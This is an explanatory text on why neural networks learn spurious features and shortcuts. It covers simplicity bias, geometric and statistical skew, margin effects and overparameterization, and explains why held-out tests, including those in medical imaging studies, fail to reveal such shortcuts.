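### Which feature a network learns first

These experiments compare networks after training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied the training process and proved that the small network they analyzed learns the spurious feature first.

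Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as "exclusive or" (XOR). Knowing only one of these two numbers doesn't help predict the label. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label in the majority group and has the opposite sign in the minority group, which makes up a share *λ* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

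| First number | Second number | Label | Third number, majority | Third number, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which at each step computes the loss on a new batch of examples and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces that loss fastest.

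In the first phase, all the weights are small. The third number correlates with the label on its own, so the updates push its weights in a consistent direction from the start. Each neuron's weight on the third number quickly comes to match the sign of the neuron's output, and these weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is about √*d* times smaller, or about 100 times smaller when each input has 10,000 numbers. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches the third number on almost every input.

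The second phase takes up most of the training. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly and with growing confidence, so they contribute less and less to each update. The spurious weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ changes at each step by an amount roughly proportional to

$$w_{\text{sp}}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right),$$

where *γ* is the network's average margin, a measure of that confidence. At *γ* = 0 the fraction is one half, and it approaches 1 as *γ* grows. The spurious weight therefore keeps growing, ever more slowly, until the fraction reaches 1 − *λ*. Meanwhile, the updates that would teach the network the XOR signal shrink exponentially.

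The main theorem covers what LaBonte and Muthukumar call a maximally strong correlation, where the minority share shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. In this case, the spurious weight never reaches its stopping point during the training period they analyse. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The theorem leaves open whether much longer training would help.

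If the minority share stays fixed as *d* grows, the spurious weight can overshoot its stopping point and then shrink, allowing the signal to grow. The evidence for this is preliminary and comes mainly from simulations with *d* = 100. With a minority share of 10%, the signal stayed suppressed throughout the run shown. With larger shares, several of the ten neurons began to learn the signal around step 500, and a network of 50 neurons eventually classified both groups perfectly. The networks still retained the spurious feature, as their neurons split into one set for the signal and another for the spurious feature.

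LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out an idealised version with a single neuron, in which the signal eventually overtakes the spurious feature. While the signal is still small, it grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 for a minority share of 10% and 0.09 for a share of 1%, so the signal takes more than four times as long to catch up when the share is 1%. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which minority examples can push capable models past the simplicity bias once the shortcut has little left to contribute.

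Real networks have more layers than the one in the proof, and real data contain many competing features. The proof also assumes fresh examples throughout training, while developers usually train on the same examples repeatedly. It still shows that a network can learn a spurious feature instead of the right rule merely because the feature is easier to learn, even when the network has enough capacity and data to learn the rule.

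### Why the bias cannot simply be switched off

The obvious remedy would be to remove the simplicity bias, but networks need it to generalise. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting a certain type of network from larger random weights. Networks with the weaker and the stronger bias both learned all 64 training examples perfectly. On the other 64 inputs, those with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true rule was simple. (When the true rule was very complex, both did badly.)

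Complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of possible rules. A learner therefore needs an equally steep preference for simple rules to avoid landing on one of the many complex rules that fit the training data by accident. The weakened network's preference was not steep enough, even though the network was about 10²⁵ times more likely to start with one of the simplest rules than with an average one.

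Whether the bias helps or hurts can depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost

$$L + N D,$$

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* the number of training examples, and *D* the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Here are some made-up numbers for the cows and camels:

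| Rule based on | *L* | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| The ground | 100 | 0.3 |
| The animal's body | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The body and small clues to who took the photograph | 10,000 | 0 |

The learner picks the ground rule with fewer than 4,500 photographs, the body rule with 4,500 to 90,000, and the third rule with more than 90,000, although the third rule will fail on pictures by a new photographer. The simplicity bias does harm in the first range, but in the second it keeps the learner from picking a complicated spurious rule. If the ground predicted the label perfectly in training, its *D* would be zero, and the learner would keep the ground rule however many photographs it had.

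Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with two spurious features, a simple colour and a more complex set of watermarks. The networks switched features at data sizes close to those predicted, with a correlation of 0.976, but they switched gradually rather than all at once.

The optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, also changes the bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser popular for its speed. In their analysis, SGD learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at once. They trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the handwriting for longer than Muon and did better on digits without the pixel. When it was bright, Muon did better on those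 digits. SGD's preference for the pixel therefore depended on its brightness as well as its simplicity.

Losing the simplicity bias made generalisation worse in another of their experiments. A network had to learn one simple mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, it learned the mapping and handled the unseen pairings correctly, but with a simplified version of Muon, it memorised the training pairings and failed on the rest.

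A more targeted approach is to fit the bias to the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this by learning a new activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, for each data set. For ordinary image classification, the learned functions barely improved on ReLU, which suggests that ReLU's simplicity bias is already close to ideal for that task. On 16 tabular data sets, where small changes in an input can matter a lot, the learned functions removed the usual performance gap between neural networks and decision trees. Where several image features competed, different activation functions led networks to rely on different features. Choosing between those functions still requires knowing which feature is the core one, or having test cases in which the features predict different labels.

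## Why a model uses a spurious feature it does not need

Simplicity bias can explain why a network overlooks a core feature that is hard to extract, but not why models also use spurious features when the core feature is just as simple and predicts the label better. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two separate causes of this behavior, both of which affect even linear classifiers.

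### A task that should be easy

To isolate these causes, Nagarajan and colleagues considered only tasks that meet five conditions, each of which excludes a more obvious reason for failure:

- The core feature predicts the label perfectly. If it did not, the spurious feature could add useful information, and even the best classifier for the training data would use it.
- The core feature has the same distribution in training and in use.
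- Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are unrelated.
- The spurious feature has only two values in training, such as grass and sand.
- The two features are separate parts of the input and are not mixed together.

In the simplest task of this kind, each photograph of a cow or camel consists of two numbers. The core number is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the spurious number is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, so every photograph lies at one of the four corners of a square. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by the weights $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{sp}}$, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive. The margin of an example is this total multiplied by the label (+1 for cow, −1 for camel), so it is positive when the prediction is right.

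The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, where size means the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Ordinary training approaches this classifier, apart from overall scale, if a linear classifier can separate the classes and training goes on long enough.

On the four points, the margin is $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ for cows on grass and camels on sand, and $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}$ for the minority groups. Any positive weight on the ground lowers the minority margin, so the core weight would have to grow to compensate. The smallest weights that give every point a margin of at least 1 are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. This is true even if 99.9% of the cows stand on grass, because the solution depends on where the points are, not on how many photographs fall on each one.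 The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the ground no weight, so it is puzzling that trained models use it.

### Geometric skew

In real images, the core feature is spread over many pixels and varies from one animal to the next. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on such data needs a larger weight norm to fit more examples. They represented each handwritten digit with 50,000 random features and trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The norm grew with the number of training images, as it did for two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more unusual examples that are hard to fit.

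The minority groups are small, so fitting them alone takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole data set. Suppose that, using core features only, it takes a norm of 10 to give every example a margin of 1, but a norm of 2 to do this for the minority alone. There is then a cheaper way to fit everything:

1. Give the spurious feature, with values of ±1, a weight of 1. Every majority example now has a margin of 1, and every minority example has a margin of −1.
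2. Use the core features to raise the minority margins by 2, from −1 to 1. This takes twice the norm needed to raise them by 1, which is 4.
3. The combined norm is $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$, less than half of 10.

This works as long as the weights added in step 2 don't push any majority example towards the wrong answer. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest possible norm, so in this case it must use the spurious feature.

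Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. If *r* is the minority's norm divided by the norm for the whole data set, their theorem states, apart from small corrections, that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The bounds are loose for the numbers above, where *r* is 0.2 and the spurious weight can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 4. They are more informative when *r* is close to 0 or 1. When the minority is tiny, *r* is close to 0 and the spurious weight is at least about 1. With a weight of 1, changing the ground from grass to sand lowers a cow's margin by 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. When fitting the minority takes almost as large a norm as fitting the whole data set, *r* is close to 1 and the spurious weight must be close to 0. Geometric skew is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the maximum-margin classifier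 to rely heavily on the spurious feature in these tasks.

To test this, the researchers added a two-valued spurious feature to the digits and reversed its link to the label in the test set. The stronger the link had been in training, the less accurate the maximum-margin classifier was on the test set, even though the core features alone could separate the training classes.

They found similar failures in a ResNet, a common type of image network. In one experiment, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different pattern for each of the ten classes. The pattern matched the class in half of the training images. When the link no longer held, accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points.

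In a more surprising case, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a model to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. They tinted nearly all the training images blue and about 20 of 18,000 green, regardless of the animal. Tint was therefore uncorrelated with the label, but accuracy still dropped by at least 20 points when every test image was green. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green colour channels. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a slightly dimmer copy of the original picture in a blue image, but the negative of that copy in a green image. A pattern in this difference that suggests a cat in blue images therefore suggests a dog in green ones. Comparing tints with labels would not reveal the problem. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

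### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, training can produce a classifier that uses the spurious feature, because developers stop training long before it reaches the maximum-margin solution. Take the four points again, with 90% of the animals on their usual ground and both weights starting at zero. The usual loss for an example with margin *m* is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, a form of cross-entropy. At the start every margin is zero, where the loss has a slope of −0.5, so all examples have equal influence on the first step. That step changes each weight in proportion to 0.5 times the average of the feature multiplied by the label:

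- For the core feature, the product is always 1, so the change is proportional to 0.5.
- For the ground, the product is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the average is 0.8 and the change is proportional to 0.4.

After one step, the weight on the ground is 80% of the weight on the animal. In general, the fraction is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

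Further training reduces this fraction, but very slowly. As the margins grow, the loss flattens and the updates shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss and is easier to analyse. With infinitesimally small steps, the weights at time *t* satisfy

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

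Time here corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by their size. For *p* = 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Training time *t* | Spurious weight as a share of the core weight |
|---|---|
| Just after the start | 80% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% |

For times of at least 1, the paper bounds the share by

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+2p}{3-2p}}{\ln(1+3t)} \;\le\; \frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{core}}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln(1+2t)}.$$

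Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/ln *t*, so halving the share requires roughly squaring the training time. Both are zero when *p* = 0.5, where there is no correlation to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same rate for all tasks that meet their five conditions and have no geometric skew. They call this effect statistical skew.

This reliance causes no errors on the four points. The core weight is always larger, so the classifier still recognises a cow on sand. But it can make errors if the spurious feature is stronger after deployment than it was in training. The researchers therefore varied both the spurious feature's strength and its link to the label when they tested neural networks.

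For these tests, they needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They built a balanced set with every image twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with one that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the uneven set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both with digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs.

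Giving minority examples more weight in the loss, a common remedy, removes only one of the two skews. If the groups count equally, the first step no longer favours the spurious feature, so the statistical skew is gone. But the maximum-margin classifier stays the same, because reweighting the examples doesn't change their positions.

### Large models and memorised exceptions

Fitting the minority separately can amount to memorising it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that this can make larger models less accurate on the minority. They gave the groups equal weight in the loss and varied the size of the model. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with sex, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large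 enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. On the bird pictures, the worst-group error rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Without the reweighting, models of every size did badly on their worst group.

The large models classified every minority example in the training data correctly but failed on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. One of their simulations had 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise about 300 minority examples, while a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise makes that feature misleading. If that happened in 20% of cases,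 there would be 600 of them. Each memorised example adds to the weight norm, so the model that relies on the spurious feature has the smaller norm. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so its training loss would be high if it relied on the spurious feature.

Two changes to the simulation support this explanation. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. They also proved that, in a linear model of the problem with one minority example in about 2,000, a sufficiently overparameterised classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A classifier without the extra capacity to memorise can keep that error below one quarter.

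If this explanation is right, discarding majority examples should also help, because a model that follows a core rule then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the photographs, and the two models had about the same average error.

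However, this doesn't fully explain why a model uses a spurious feature it does not need. The core feature in the simulations and the proof is noisy, so the spurious feature provides information that the core feature lacks.

### Training towards large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that a model could fail severely even when a core feature predicted the label perfectly and the model was not oversized. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 numbers. One was the label itself, as +1 or −1, and another was a spurious feature, +10 or −10, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier could classify every example correctly with a single weight, and it had fewer weights than there were training examples.

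Ordinary training produced a classifier that got every training example right. In the test data, where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It got about 90% of the majority examples right, but only about 30% of the minority examples. It was still no better than chance after 100,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The loss had fallen to about one billionth by then, so training was not stuck.

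Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the maximum-margin solution that cross-entropy training approaches. Because the spurious feature is ten times larger than the core feature, a weight of only 0.1 on it gives every majority example a margin of 1. With enough noise features, the classifier can then memorise the minority examples using small weights, with little effect on the majority. For example, setting the noise weights equal to one cow's noise values adds about 298 to that cow's margin but typically changes any other example's margin by only about 17, up or down. The four-point data set has no noise features, so its maximum-margin classifier ignores the ground.

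The researchers proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if the minority makes up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough noise features, and the spurious feature is large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. Nagarajan and colleagues proved only that the spurious weight is positive, not that it causes errors. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a classifier with a positive spurious weight still gets every test example right.

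The logistic loss always falls as a margin grows, so training keeps increasing margins that are already large. The maximum-margin solution requires every margin to reach a minimum but lets some be much larger than others. If all margins had to be equal, using the spurious feature would make the task harder, because it raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's. Puli and colleagues proved that in their task, with fewer features than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. They designed "margin control" losses, which start to rise again once a margin passes a set point. With these losses, the linear classifier reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

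They also tried four versions of margin control on real data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs:

| Task | Ordinary training | Margin control |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Birds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Abusive comments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The improvement suggests that large margins are part of the problem in real networks too, but the remaining errors are large enough that there may be other causes.

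### The effect of training settings

Whether a model relies on a feature it does not need also depends on the training settings. In the hair-colour task, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate (the size of the steps) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training). Accuracy was better when both were high, and the researchers suggest that high values keep the margins from growing too far.

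In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit of high learning rates on eight data sets with spurious features, including one in which colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. They offer a different explanation, in which networks trained with large steps make confident mistakes on minority examples. Cross-entropy assigns a high loss to such mistakes, which leads to large corrections. Nagarajan and colleagues assumed tiny steps when they derived the slow decay, so their result doesn't cover this case.

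*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports their analysis of the start of training. It derives a condition under which a network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature. The strength of the spurious feature, multiplied by 2*α* − 1, must exceed the strength of the core feature, where *α* plays the same role as *p* above. At 90% agreement, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If the two are equally strong, the network learns the core feature faster, just as 0.5 exceeds 0.4 in the four-point example. The network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed shows a similar slowdown once its majority margins have grown.

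Whether a model uses a spurious feature also depends on the loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression, which minimises the squared difference between output and label, on data where the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. With more examples than weights and no regularisation, the regression on average learns no link between the spurious feature and the label. This fits the explanation based on margins, since squared error penalises outputs that overshoot their target as well as those that fall short.

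Adding ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared weight norm, makes the regression use the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a certain type of very wide model behaves as if it had this penalty even when the penalty is set to zero. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models. In the regression, a very strong penalty eventually shrinks all outputs, including the part that comes from the spurious feature.

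In the regression model, there is a range in which a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature, and the penalty that gives the lowest error on new data from the same source falls in that range. A developer who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore get a model that relies on the spurious feature to some extent.

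## Why held-out tests miss the problem

Developers usually make a held-out test by setting aside some of their cases at random, so the test has the same gaps as the training data. If 5% of the cases break the link between a spurious feature and the label, about 5% of the test cases will break it too. If no case in the collection breaks it, no test case will either, however large the test is.

### Planted correlations in breast scans

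*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect with real MRI scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients. Each scan consists of about 250 cross-sections, or slices, and the models had to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. The researchers set aside slices from 150 randomly chosen patients as a test set. They then built the training and validation sets so that an irrelevant property matched the label perfectly. In one version, all slices with a tumour came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all slices without one came from 3-tesla scanners. The validation set contained different patients from the training set but the same planted correlation, as an ordinary held-out test would. The test set did not contain the correlation.

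The ranges in the table cover two network architectures:

| Property linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 71–75% | 77–79% |
| Scanner's field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70–75% | 74–77% |

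In the field strength and orientation experiments, the models did little better than chance on the test set. Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different patients and got the same result. Looking at the images would not have revealed the problem with field strength, because people cannot see the difference between the two kinds of scan.

Tuning would not have helped either. The researchers tried many combinations of training settings and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, which is standard practice. Without a planted correlation, even models trained on 600 patients reached only 76–79% validation accuracy. A model that relied only on signs of tumours would therefore probably have scored lower than one that identified the scanner.

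The planted correlation was perfect in all five cases, but it did not always reduce performance. A single slice probably shows little about which type of surgery a patient will have, so the networks could hardly use that correlation. For ethnicity, part of the drop may come from a smaller training set, which had 4,974 images compared with 6,490 for the models in the first row.

### What the average conceals

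Real correlations are rarely perfect, so a held-out test usually contains some cases that could expose the shortcut. The trouble is that they barely affect the average. Suppose 95% of test cases follow the correlation and a model gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 60% of the other 5% right. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 96.1\%.$$

A second model ignores the spurious feature and gets 96% right in both groups, so its average is also 96%. A developer who compares the averages will choose the first model. If the two groups are equally common where the model is used, the first model will be right 79% of the time, compared with 96% for the second.

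Reporting the groups separately would show the difference, but not very precisely. With 1,000 test cases, the failing group has 50 members, and the 95% interval on its accuracy is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx \pm 14 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The interval on the overall average is only about ±1.2 points, which makes the average look more trustworthy than it is. Narrowing the group's interval to ±5 points would take about 370 cases from that group, or about 7,400 test cases in total if the mix stayed the same.

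It is cheaper to collect the rare cases on purpose. The bird pictures from earlier sections, a benchmark called Waterbirds, do this artificially. Its creators pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. About 95% of the birds in the training set appear on the matching background, but in the test set each kind of bird appears on each background equally often. Researchers can then report worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background:

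$$\min_{g} P(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g).$$

When the groups are small, this measure tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of four groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest observed accuracy will average between 85% and 86%. A modest gap between the worst group and the rest may therefore be due to chance.

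### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires knowing and labeling the groups. In medicine, a single diagnostic label often covers several visually distinct kinds of case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification.

Their main example is a model trained on the NIH collection of chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its AUROC on held-out images was 0.87, about the same as in an earlier published study. But a radiologist who reviewed the model's errors found that many of the cases it missed were patients without a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat the condition, so it normally appears on an X-ray only after diagnosis.

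The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated patients most need a detector, because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The comparison does not prove that the model relied on the drains, since patients with and without one may differ in other ways, such as how far the lung had collapsed. Either way, the overall score overstated how well the model would find new cases.

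A model can do worse on a subgroup without relying on a spurious feature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is rough.

The usual advice is to evaluate a model on each relevant subset of the test data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* suggests marking these subsets, for example by scanner, medical characteristics or patient demographics, and notes that this requires metadata. Hospital records may not include the right metadata, and would rarely include whether a drain is visible. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing results by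 recorded categories cannot expose failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Training methods that try to raise worst-group accuracy have the same problem, because they typically assume that developers can already define the groups (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). Some methods search for minority cases without labels, but people still have to work out what those cases have in common.

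### Equal scores, different models

In the examples so far, relying on the shortcut either raises the held-out score or causes errors that the score hides. A test can also fail to distinguish between a good model and a bad one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and developers can't use the held-out test to choose between them.

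D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the spurious feature adds information. They describe a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model for that data had to use the ink. When a problem is underspecified, a model without the shortcut could score just as well, but whether training produces that model may depend on chance.

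To test for this, the researchers trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. After confirming that the models scored nearly the same on a held-out test, they ran stress tests, which check behaviour the ordinary test does not cover, such as accuracy on a particular subgroup or on images from new equipment. If the models agree on the ordinary test but differ on the stress tests, the training procedure does not control that behaviour, and it varies with the seed.

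One of their medical examples was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a kind of eye damage, in retinal photographs. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the stage in which a network trained on ordinary photographs learns the medical task. The AUROC varied more between versions on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test of 3,712 images. Scores vary more on a smaller test anyway, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for test size (p = 0.007). They also compared how well two versions' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two versions were nearly identical in this respect for each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different for the new one.

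The effect is easier to see in ordinary photographs, where the tests are larger. Fifty copies of a standard image network averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

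These two experiments show that the models differ, but not that they rely on different spurious features. An experiment with language models comes closer to showing this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model, differing only in random seed, to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the answer in sentences where the pronoun could refer to a person with a certain occupation. These sentences contained enough other clues to identify the right noun. Across occupations, the correlation between this effect and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the version. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so the random seed alone mattered about as much as the choice of model. Versions with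 stronger gender correlations were not noticeably more accurate on the main task, which means that the shortcut was unnecessary.

A Case Western Reserve University study, published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, gives an example from materials science. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues compared two neural networks that estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. The input is a diffractogram, a record of how the material scatters X-rays. The relevant signals are the Bragg reflections, patterns produced by the crystal structure.

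Both networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, and one had also trained on simulated diffractograms. (*Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the university by Yue, Mehdi and colleagues, describes a simulator for this alloy.) The researchers then fine-tuned each network on only 250 real diffractograms. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, indicated that the network trained on simulations used the Bragg reflections, while the other used background texture and pixel noise.

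The two networks differed in their earlier training as well as their random seed, so the comparison suggests that simulated data helped one of them find the right signal. It also illustrates that a high score is little evidence of what a prediction is based on. With only 250 real examples, background noise may well have been correlated with the samples' composition, and test samples measured in the same way would have the same correlation.

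Because of underspecification, a good result on a stress test applies only to the trained model that was tested. A new version from the same code and data may fail the same test, so developers need to repeat it after retraining, even if the held-out score is unchanged.

### Testing at other sites

Medical researchers often test a model on data from another hospital, a practice called external validation. This can expose a shortcut that a held-out test misses. The pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues and the COVID-19 detectors of DeGrave and colleagues all did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis. Hospitals began using it based on the company's internal validation, but it performed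 substantially worse in an independent external test.

However, an outside test exposes a shortcut only if the correlation is weaker at the new site. For the model in the averaging example, which is right in 98% of the cases that follow the correlation and 60% of those that don't, the expected accuracy depends on the mix:

| Cases at the new site that follow the correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
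| 95% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 61.9% |

If the new site has the same 95% mix, the model gets the same score, and its developers may wrongly conclude that it has learned the disease. Testing at a new site catches the hospital marker relatively easily, because a third hospital will probably use a different one. Chest drains are harder to catch because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. An outside test set collected from routine records would probably also consist mostly of treated patients, making the model look better than it is at finding untreated ones.

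Testing at more sites makes it more likely that the correlation will fail to hold at one of them. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* had data from only one external site, and states that a larger study at several sites would be needed to assess its heart model's robustness properly. But ten hospitals that all treat patients before taking the X-ray share the same gap in their data. When a shortcut is suspected, testing at one site chosen because it works differently, such as a clinic that takes X-rays before any treatment, can be more informative. Reporting results separately for patients with and without drains would also help, even at the original hospital.

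A lower score at a new site is also hard to interpret. The new hospital may have blurrier images, more difficult cases or a different standard for labelling a disease, and any of these can lower the score of a model that uses only core features. Finding the reason for the drop takes further tests.

Testing on stored data from another site also cannot show how a model will work in a clinic. Reinke and colleagues mention a Google Health system for diabetic retinopathy that was highly accurate on existing images but had problems in use, partly because of the conditions in which staff took the photographs.

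### Current practice in surgical AI

Reinke and colleagues examined how researchers test models that analyse surgical videos, such as those that identify instruments or recognise the stage of a procedure. A panel of 92 experts listed common pitfalls, including spurious correlation. For example, a model may learn to recognise a particular type of scope, the members of a surgical team or the layout of an operating room.

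Most tests in the field are too small to detect such problems. In a review of 46 papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference, about three quarters used surgical video. The median data set had 22 test videos, and the smallest had two. If a correlation fails to hold in 5% of operations, a test with 22 videos will contain about one of those operations.

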